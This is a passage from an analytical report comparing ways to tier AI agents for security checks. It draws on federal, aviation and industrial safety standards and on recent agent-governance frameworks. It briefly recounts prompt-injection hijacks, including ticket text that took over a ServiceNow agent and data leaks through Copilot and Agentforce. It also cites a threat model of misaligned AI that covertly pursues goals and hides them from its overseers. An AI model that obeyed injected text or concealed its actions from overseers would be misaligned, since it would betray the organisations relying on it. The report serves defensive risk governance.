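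The highest of the three ratings becomes the system's overall level, under a rule called the high-water mark. NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006) explains that the three kinds of loss usually affect one another. For example, an attacker who can alter the list of authorised users can add their own name and then read everything. The overall level determines which of three sets of security controls the agency must start from.

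The rule gives different results for Agent A, the inbox assistant, depending on whose mailbox it handles. In each case below, A has the same model and the same two permissions, reading and sending. The ratings are illustrative.

| Loss | Room-booking mailbox | Contracts officer | Officer whose mailbox can reset a payment system's password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
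| Integrity | Low | Moderate | High |
| Availability | Low | Low | Low |
| Overall | Low | Moderate | High |

The contracts officer's ratings match an example in Radack's bulletin, which rates sensitive contract information moderate, moderate and low. In the last column, an attacker who takes over A could reset the password and redirect payments that the agency depends on. Radack says agencies must protect password files at the level of the most critical information on the system. A mailbox that receives reset links should get the same protection.

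A list of permissions isn't enough to set A's tier. Permission to read and send mail can mean low, moderate or high impact, depending on what is in the mailbox and what it can unlock, so a reviewer has to check both. Tiering by access comes close to the federal method only if access includes the value of what the agent can reach.

The high-water mark rule can initially assign a system controls it doesn't need. A weather service whose data is all public could be rated high-impact because lives depend on its availability. It would then start with the controls for high-impact systems, including those for secrecy, though NIST lets agencies tailor the controls afterwards.

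The ratings also leave out the likelihood of a loss, which an earlier draft included. Route Fifty's *Feds finalize standards for rating security risk* (2004) reports that the draft of FIPS 199 had three levels of risk. NIST received 32 comments, most of them about risk assessment and threats, and the final version had three levels of impact instead. Agencies consider likelihood later, when they adjust their controls to specific threats and costs. Rating impact first would suit AI agents well, because the damage from a hijack is easier to estimate than its likelihood.

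### How complexity changes the checks

DO-254, the counterpart of DO-178C for aircraft electronics, separates simple devices from complex ones. FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022) classes a device as simple only if a "comprehensive combination of deterministic tests and analyses" can ensure that it works correctly in all foreseeable conditions, with no anomalous behaviour. Exhaustive testing isn't required, because analysis can cover what tests can't reach. The developer has to justify the classification from the design, for example from the number of functions, interfaces and internal states. Every other device is complex, and a device built entirely from simple parts may be complex too. EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)*, the European guidance, uses the same definition.

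The consequences of failure determine a device's level, however complex it is, but the developer of a complex device has to follow the full DO-254 process. For a simple device, the developer only has to define the functions, verify them completely, track versions and check that each unit matches the design. At level D, where a failure would have only minor effects, the FAA doesn't require developers to use its hardware guidance, even for complex devices.

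IEC 61508 treats complexity in a similar way. Its type A devices fail in well-known, predictable ways and have enough failure data to show it. All other devices are type B. Controllers are usually type B, because their software makes it impossible to know every way they could fail.

Lundteigen works through the example of a pressure sensor that has to meet SIL 2. If the sensor is type A and 75% of its failures are either harmless or detected in time, one sensor is enough. If it is type B, engineers have to add a second sensor to meet the same level, even when 85% of failures are harmless or detected in time, because they understand the type B sensor less well.

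Consequence mostly sets the level of scrutiny and complexity the method, but complexity also affects the amount of work. A simple aircraft device needs much less documentation than a complex one at the same level, and Analog Devices' *Low complexity vs type A* notes that some requirements of IEC 61508 don't apply to low-complexity systems. Omron's *How do the requirements of IEC 61508 change* quotes guidance that rigour depends on the safety integrity level and other factors. Complexity can also rule out a design. Under the usual route in IEC 61508, a type B device cannot be used without a backup at any safety integrity level if fewer than 60% of its failures are harmless or detected.

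Supporters of tiering by generality could argue that breadth is a kind of complexity, since the number of functions is one of the FAA's criteria. That would be a fair argument about how to test two agents that could do the same damage. But the distinction between simple and complex does little to separate one language-model agent from another. Nobody can analyse even the small model in Agent A well enough to rule out anomalous behaviour, so Agent A is complex, and so is Agent D, the frontier coding agent. The distinction is more useful for separating the model from the software around it. A gate that compares each recipient's address with a fixed list could well count as simple, although hundreds of such gates in one company may together be complex.

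For devices with a long record of reliable use, IEC 61508 has another route, which skips the division into types A and B. The standard doesn't fix how long the record must be, but the certification company Exida suggests 30 million hours across at least ten applications. Running around the clock, 10,000 copies of an agent would reach that many hours in 125 days. But Lundteigen warns that a software upgrade can make the earlier data invalid, and developers replace their models every few months. Ordinary use also shows little about attacks that nobody has tried yet.

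### The skill of the attacker

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls, deals with attacks more directly. It has five grades of vulnerability analysis, each of which specifies how capable an attacker the product must withstand. The attacker's ability is basic in the first two grades, "enhanced-basic" in the third, "moderate" in the fourth and "high" in the fifth. Evaluators estimate how much ability an attack needs from the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment it takes.

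An attacker's skill affects the chance of harm, but it also tends to rise with the potential damage, because skilled attackers have more reason to spend time on valuable targets. Agent A may need to withstand only mass-produced attacks if it handles room bookings, but it may need to withstand a determined specialist if its mailbox gives access to a payment system.

Tests of agents would also be easier to interpret if reports described the attacker. Claude Opus 5 resisted nearly all the coding attacks from one automated attacker, but hardly any from a version of that attacker that had trained for longer.

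Capability fits naturally into a tiering scheme here. When a company adopts a model that is better at hacking, it could require the boundary around the agent to withstand a higher grade of attacker.

Capable models may also make the scale itself unreliable, because an attack is rated as difficult if it takes an expert a long time. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra took over the Zero Energy test network at a median cost of $168. If real attackers can buy that kind of skill, evaluators who still treat expertise as scarce will overrate a product's protection.

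### Current advice on agents

Security organisations have begun to apply these practices to agents. Most of their advice, including that of the Australian Signals Directorate and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is about access.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. It lists failures such as hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and errors that cascade from one agent to another. It doesn't sort agents into levels, but its principle of "least agency" applies least privilege to autonomy as well as access. Under this principle, a company that needs an agent to draft replies shouldn't also let it decide when to send them. The measure is therefore access and autonomy, and an agent running on a very general model can have little of either.

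Silverlock gives more detailed advice in *The Agent Access Model*, published by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Silverlock would give an agent a separate credential for each task, which expires when the task ends. Software outside the model would check every tool call and network connection against the task's limits. The agent can't ask for wider access partway through, since that requires a new task with a new authorisation.

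In Silverlock's example, an agent collects a report from a payment processor every night, compares it with two of the company's ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. Before the agent receives the protected data, the system closes the agent's connections to the processor and to vendor support, leaving only the finance channel open. If any part of the system fails to confirm the new restrictions, the agent doesn't get the data. An attacker who had hijacked the agent therefore couldn't send the ledgers to either outside company.

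The finance channel could still carry a false or misleading summary, and Silverlock acknowledges that the scheme doesn't make every permitted output safe. The scheme will also block some harmless work, especially at first. Cloudflare sells services that could enforce such limits, so it has an interest in recommending them.

Silverlock doesn't propose tiers, but the scheme suggests assigning them to tasks, much as IEC 61508 assigns levels to protective functions. The same agent service could then run the nightly ledger task in a high tier and a summary of public exchange rates in a low one. This works only if the credentials and the network keep the two tasks apart. If a hijacked agent could carry access from one task to the other, both would belong in the high tier.

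### Systems without a specification

A serious objection to borrowing from these standards is that they were written for components whose correct behaviour someone can specify. The FAA calls a correct and complete set of requirements the "cornerstone" of its process. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, DO-178C requires developers to show that software performs its intended functions and nothing else, and to link every line of code to a specification. Lundteigen gives the example of a software requirement that the system shut down within 500 milliseconds of detecting high pressure. An inbox assistant's judgement has no comparable requirement, and no line in a language model corresponds to a rule about forwarding messages.

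Engineers raised a milder version of this objection in the 1980s, when programmable controllers began to replace electrical relays. Many doubted that software was fit for safety work, because its logic was harder to see, faults could stay hidden for years and anyone could change it easily. IEC 61508 grew out of the effort to address those doubts. But those controllers ran code that people had written for a known purpose, so the precedent is only slightly encouraging for language models.

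The usual reply is that an organisation can assess the consequences of a failure without specifying correct behaviour. To rate A under FIPS 199, a reviewer asks what would happen if the mailbox leaked, and the answer is the same whether the cause is a bug, a hijack or a bad decision by the model. Aviation engineers also assess the effects of failure before they apply DO-178C. But without a specification the assessment is more pessimistic, because the reviewer has to assume the worst action within the agent's reach.

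This reply defends the levels but not the methods that go with them. If a company decided that D needed the equivalent of level A, nobody could meet the 71 objectives for the model, and the company would learn from the rating only that it had a problem.

IEC 61508 suggests a way around this. In a chemical plant, an ordinary control system runs the process, and a separate safety system steps in if the process becomes dangerous. The engineers' risk analysis accounts for malfunctions in the control system, and the demanding requirements fall mainly on the safety system. A company could treat the language model like the ordinary control system and put the demanding requirements on the gate that checks the model's actions. The gate can enforce an exact rule such as "Never pay a new recipient more than $1,000 without approval". The agent's level would then determine how reliable the gate has to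 be. If no gate can be that reliable, the company can reduce the agent's access until a lower level is enough.

A gate still can't help with Agent C, the frontier model without tools, and the older methods would give C very different ratings. Under FIPS 199 it would get a low rating, because an answer that helped someone make a weapon wouldn't expose the agency's data, alter its records or interrupt its services. An aviation-style assessment, based on whether a failure could kill people, might give C the highest level. A reviewer would need to test C's capability before choosing between those ratings.

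## Published schemes for tiering agents

Singapore launched a governance framework for AI agents at the World Economic Forum on 22 January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents it as the first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents, and Raji and Bashir knew of no other formal framework devoted to agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote the framework, revised it in May and June after more than 60 companies commented.

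### Factors without a score

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions that the agent's tools and permissions allow. Autonomy is the agent's freedom to choose how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and how closely people supervise it. A software agent that can browse the web and change files, but needs approval at every step, has a large action-space and little autonomy. An agent that freely searches files to diagnose a fault, but cannot change any, has more autonomy and a smaller action-space.

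For a risk assessment, IMDA lists ten factors, five that affect the damage and five that affect its likelihood:

| What makes a failure worse | What makes a failure more likely |
|---|---|
| Work that tolerates few errors, such as payments | Freedom to choose its own steps |
| Access to sensitive data | A complex task |
| Access to external systems | Exposure to external systems |
| Power to change things, or a wide range of actions | An outside company that supplies or runs the agent |
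| Actions that are hard to reverse | A complex system, such as several interacting agents |

External systems appear in both columns because they can bring in an attacker's text and send out private data. Neither column includes the model's generality. Task complexity is the closest factor to it, but a narrow agent can have a complex task.

IMDA gives no weights, scores or tiers, so each company has to make its own rule from the factors. Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, assigns tiers to IT requests rather than to whole agents. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

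| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolves them with the user; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2 | 30% | Corrections to accounts or to links between systems | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 3 | 10% | Production deployments, security changes | Nothing |

Dayos treats everything in Tier 1 as reversible, which is doubtful for password resets, because a second reset cannot take back what an intruder read in between. The agent also reads each request and judges how urgent and complex it is. In AppOmni's tests of ServiceNow, text in a ticket was enough to take over the agent that categorised it. Tier 3 is therefore safe only if the agent's account lacks permission to make Tier 3 changes.

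The drug company MSD sorts agents into five levels of agency, based on factors including their permissions, the data they use and how closely people oversee them. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, and those in the middle get an AI impact assessment. At the higher levels, MSD adds a review of how the agent fits into the company's computer systems, with testing where appropriate. It won't enable the highest levels until it has software that enforces its policies while agents run. By default, it also confines agents built into other companies' products to those products, which leaves fewer connections to check.

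For agents in general, IMDA recommends testing the whole workflow, including whether the agent calls the right tools with the right permissions. It also recommends that a person approve high-stakes or irreversible actions and that companies release agents gradually. To test access, consultants for the property developer City Developments Limited logged in to accounts with restricted access and tried, over several turns of conversation, to get the company's agent to reveal data those users weren't allowed to see. This kind of test examines what people can actually get from an agent, which a list of permissions may not show.

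IMDA's advice on changes to an agent does take some account of the model. Rewording its instructions may need only a light review, while a new model or more autonomy may need a full one. A company that follows this advice would reassess an agent after moving it to a model better at hacking, even if the agent's permissions stayed the same.

### Two frameworks called ARC

Singapore's government technology agency and a local university published the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework in December 2025. The framework, described in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, uses "capabilities" to mean actions, such as making business transactions or sending official messages to outsiders. IMDA also treats "capabilities" as a synonym for action-space, so a company that says it tiers agents by capability may be tiering them by access.

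The framework lists possible risks for each of 13 capabilities and for an agent's components and design. A reviewer rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, and drops any that fall below the company's thresholds. Each remaining risk has controls at three levels. Level 0 controls are mandatory, Level 1 controls should be adopted or adapted, and Level 2 controls are best practice for high-risk systems.

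In a worked example, a research agent that searches the web starts with 38 possible risks. Its company sets thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which leaves 10 risks and 17 controls. For an agent that builds web apps for people who can't program, a second company starts with 48 risks and keeps 25. The second company uses a lower threshold for likelihood, so the larger number of remaining risks reflects its caution as well as the agent's access.

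Separate thresholds for impact and likelihood can discard the wrong risks, because a large enough loss can outweigh a lower chance. With the research company's settings, a reviewer would drop a catastrophic risk rated 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood, but keep a moderate one rated 3 and 4. A company could avoid this problem by keeping every risk with the highest impact rating, however unlikely it seems.

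*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), the other scheme called ARC, has a stricter rule for severe risks. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. Five mainly concern access: what the agent may do, which systems it reaches, how sensitive its data is, how data can leave, and whether it controls other agents. Three cover the scale of its decisions, how many people a failure would affect, and whether anyone can undo the failure. Three more cover harm that builds up through chains of actions, memory or combined data, and the last is autonomy. None of the twelve measures how capable or general the model is.

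An agent goes into Tier 3 if it scores 3 on any dimension, or if its user can only observe it. Liu and colleagues call this a "critical dimension" approach, because low scores elsewhere cannot offset one high score. Their example is an adviser that reads regulated medical or financial data. Its average score is 1.42, but its score of 3 for data sensitivity puts it in the top tier.

| Tier | Scores | Examples of controls |
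|---|---|---|
| 1 | All dimensions score 1 | Documentation, basic human oversight, audit logs |
| 2 | The highest score is 2 | Limits on behaviour, a kill switch, enhanced monitoring |
| 3 | Any dimension scores 3, or the user can only observe | Outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators, possibly board approval |

The published rule also gives an average score of 1.5 or more as a reason for Tier 2. An agent with that average must have scored at least 2 somewhere, which already rules out Tier 1, so the average never changes the result. Apart from the separate autonomy level, the tier is the highest score, like the high-water mark for US government systems.

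Because the rule takes the highest of so many scores, it puts few agents in the lowest tier. When Liu and colleagues applied it to typical profiles of seven kinds of agent, four came out in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. Even a tool that only suggests code reached Tier 2, because it remembers the current session and may see confidential code. Liu and colleagues accept that some people will find the scheme too restrictive, but argue that early warnings help developers build safeguards before a product is finished. A company with limited money for testing would still need a way to rank the agents within Tier 3.

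### Duties by use and by training compute

The EU AI Act makes some of these distinctions legally binding. Liu and colleagues say that lawmakers did not consider agents when setting its scope, because they wrote it before agents became common. The Act has no separate category for agents, but its definition of an AI system allows for varying degrees of autonomy and is broad enough to include them.

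One part of the EU AI Act classifies AI systems by their use. A system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts, or if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. Its provider must manage its risks, make it keep logs, design it so that people can oversee it, and show that it is accurate and secure. A system on the list is exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural task, poses no significant risk and doesn't profile people. The classification therefore depends partly on how narrow the system's task is, regardless of how narrow the underlying model is.

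These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

The other part covers general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. The Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it could pose across the EU, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Because they apply to the developer, they don't help a company decide which of its own agents to check first.

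Training compute is easy to count but is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. If that compute fell by two thirds each year, a model that takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train this year could be matched two years later with about 0.6 × 10²⁵, and the later model would not be presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission can still designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the criteria it must consider include a model's autonomy and access to tools, so even this part of the Act doesn't depend on capability alone.

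### Conditions that must hold together

Under the TrustX rule, one bad property is enough for the top tier. Anthropic's first autonomy threat model, which concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, requires several together. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic applies it to AI systems that meet three conditions:

1. People rely on them heavily.
2. They have extensive access to sensitive assets.
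3. They have at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals autonomously and to hide this from the people overseeing them.

Anthropic considers it plausible that such a system's actions could permanently and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Access is central to this threat, which an earlier risk document on Claude Mythos Preview described in terms of a model with "access to powerful affordances within an organization". The system would probably also need to be able to plan and to conceal its actions. Heavy reliance on the system adds to the danger, presumably because people check its work less and find it harder to stop using it.

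Anthropic says the threat model applies to Mythos 5.1, which is somewhat better at covert action than the company's earlier models. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests have made the company less certain. The threat model supports a risk assessment of Anthropic's models but doesn't assign a tier to each agent. It also leaves out ordinary damage, such as a stolen mailbox, so a company could not use it as its only test.

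### Four agents under three schemes

The table applies the published criteria of three of these schemes to the four illustrative agents. The TrustX results follow the wording of its scoring guide.

| Agent | TrustX | EU AI Act | Anthropic's first autonomy threat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: inbox assistant | Tier 3 | Usually neither set of duties | Does not apply |
| B: logged-in browsing agent | Tier 3 | Duties for the model's developer if the model poses systemic risk | Usually does not apply |
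| C: frontier model without tools | Tier 2 or 3 | Duties for the model's developer | Does not apply |
| D: frontier coding agent with production credentials | Tier 3 | Duties for the model's developer; high-risk duties only for certain uses | Applies if the company relies on it heavily |

A reaches Tier 3 because it can send data outside the company and cannot recall a sent message. IMDA assigns no tier, but it also uses email to outsiders as an example of an action that is hard to reverse. Under the EU AI Act, A would normally trigger neither set of duties, because sorting mail isn't on the high-risk list and a small model may well fall below the compute threshold. A could become high-risk without any change to its permissions if a company used it to filter job applications.

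These results are compatible because the schemes address different harms. TrustX is meant to help an organisation govern its own agents. The EU's list of uses is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights, while Anthropic's threat model concerns catastrophe. But a company would make a serious mistake with A if it took "not high-risk" under the Act to mean "needs little checking".

C would be in at least Tier 2 because it remembers the current conversation. Under the scoring guide, any agent whose failure could affect the whole company or the public gets a 3, which would put a public version of C in Tier 3. But Liu and colleagues, in their own example, give a 1 on that dimension to a group of assistants that includes customer-facing ones. Neither result reflects C's main danger, because a weak chatbot with the same users and memory would get the same scores. The EU's compute threshold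 distinguishes a frontier model from a weak one, but it doesn't measure what either model knows about weapons.

Only D is likely to meet all of Anthropic's conditions. A and B have access to private data, but A lacks the skill for a covert plan and B's access usually covers only one person's accounts. C has the skill but no access. In this respect, Anthropic's approach matches an expected-harm calculation, in which one factor close to zero makes the product small.

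The TrustX rule is more useful when a reviewer may be wrong about one of the other factors. Before EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot appeared to have no way to send data outside, so it might have stayed out of the top tier under a rule that required both sensitive data and a way to send it out. Under the TrustX rule, a high score for data sensitivity alone would have put it there. But the rule also puts the medical adviser in the top tier, even if it never reads strangers' text and really has no way to send data out.

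### How little has been tested

Neither ARC paper reports testing its scheme against past incidents or checking whether two assessors would give the same agent the same result. Each risk in the Singaporean ARC's draft register is supported by a real example or a study, which shows that the risk exists but not that the ratings predict which agents will fail. The paper leaves validation of its risks and controls to future work. IMDA's case studies describe what companies did, and its tests examine particular agents, not its list of factors.

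The research literature does little to fill this gap. Raji and Bashir reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers on agent governance, nearly all of them conceptual or legal. They classify only one as empirical, a qualitative study of practitioners' views. Their search ended in 2025 and excluded work without peer review, so it could not have found tests of the newest schemes.

Assessors seem likely to disagree about scores. Liu and colleagues list subjective scoring as a main limitation, and their profile of a typical payment agent illustrates it. Under their guide, an agent with "full transaction execution authority" scores 3, and they describe payment agents as carrying out purchases and payments. Yet they score the payment agent 1 for what it may do and 1 for reversibility, which puts it in Tier 2, below the adviser that only makes recommendations. An assessor who followed the guide's wording would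 put the payment agent in Tier 3.

A rule based on the highest of twelve scores also magnifies small errors. Suppose an agent deserves no 3s, but an assessor has a 3% chance of wrongly giving one on each dimension. If the errors are independent, the agent has about a 31% chance of ending up in the top tier (1 − 0.97¹²). This mistake would lead to some unnecessary testing, but it is safer than placing an agent in too low a tier. In an inexpensive trial, several reviewers could score the same 50 agents separately and compare the tiers.

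### Agents that outgrow their tier

Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, object to relying on fixed tiers because agents change too much to stay in one category. They propose tracking how decision authority, process autonomy and accountability shift between people and AI systems, and adjusting the controls as a system approaches or crosses a threshold.

An agent's tier can become outdated as the agent gains permissions. Suppose a company puts an assistant in the lowest tier in January, when it can only book rooms. The assistant gains access to calendars in March, email in May and a company credit card in July. If the company reviews its tiers every January, an agent that reads email from strangers and spends money will have the lightest checks for half a year. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme gives only a snapshot.

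*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* argues that Engin and Hand's approach is appealing but hard to put into practice, because someone would have to measure each dimension accurately and set the thresholds. Accountability, for example, has no obvious unit of measurement. A reviewer with 200 agents to process needs a rule that assigns each one to a tier, and developers need to know in advance which checks their agents will have to pass.

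The two positions differ mostly in how often agents are reclassified, because a company that adds controls whenever an agent crosses a threshold is also sorting agents into tiers. Access is easier to track continuously than accountability, because a new credential or connection usually leaves a record. A company could keep a few fixed tiers and reassess an agent whenever its tools, connections or model change, as IMDA and Liu and colleagues both recommend.

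Some changes would still go unnoticed. The Agentforce agents became more exposed when a web domain on their approved list expired, although nobody had changed their settings. A company therefore also needs to review its agents at fixed intervals, and more often for those that could do the most damage.
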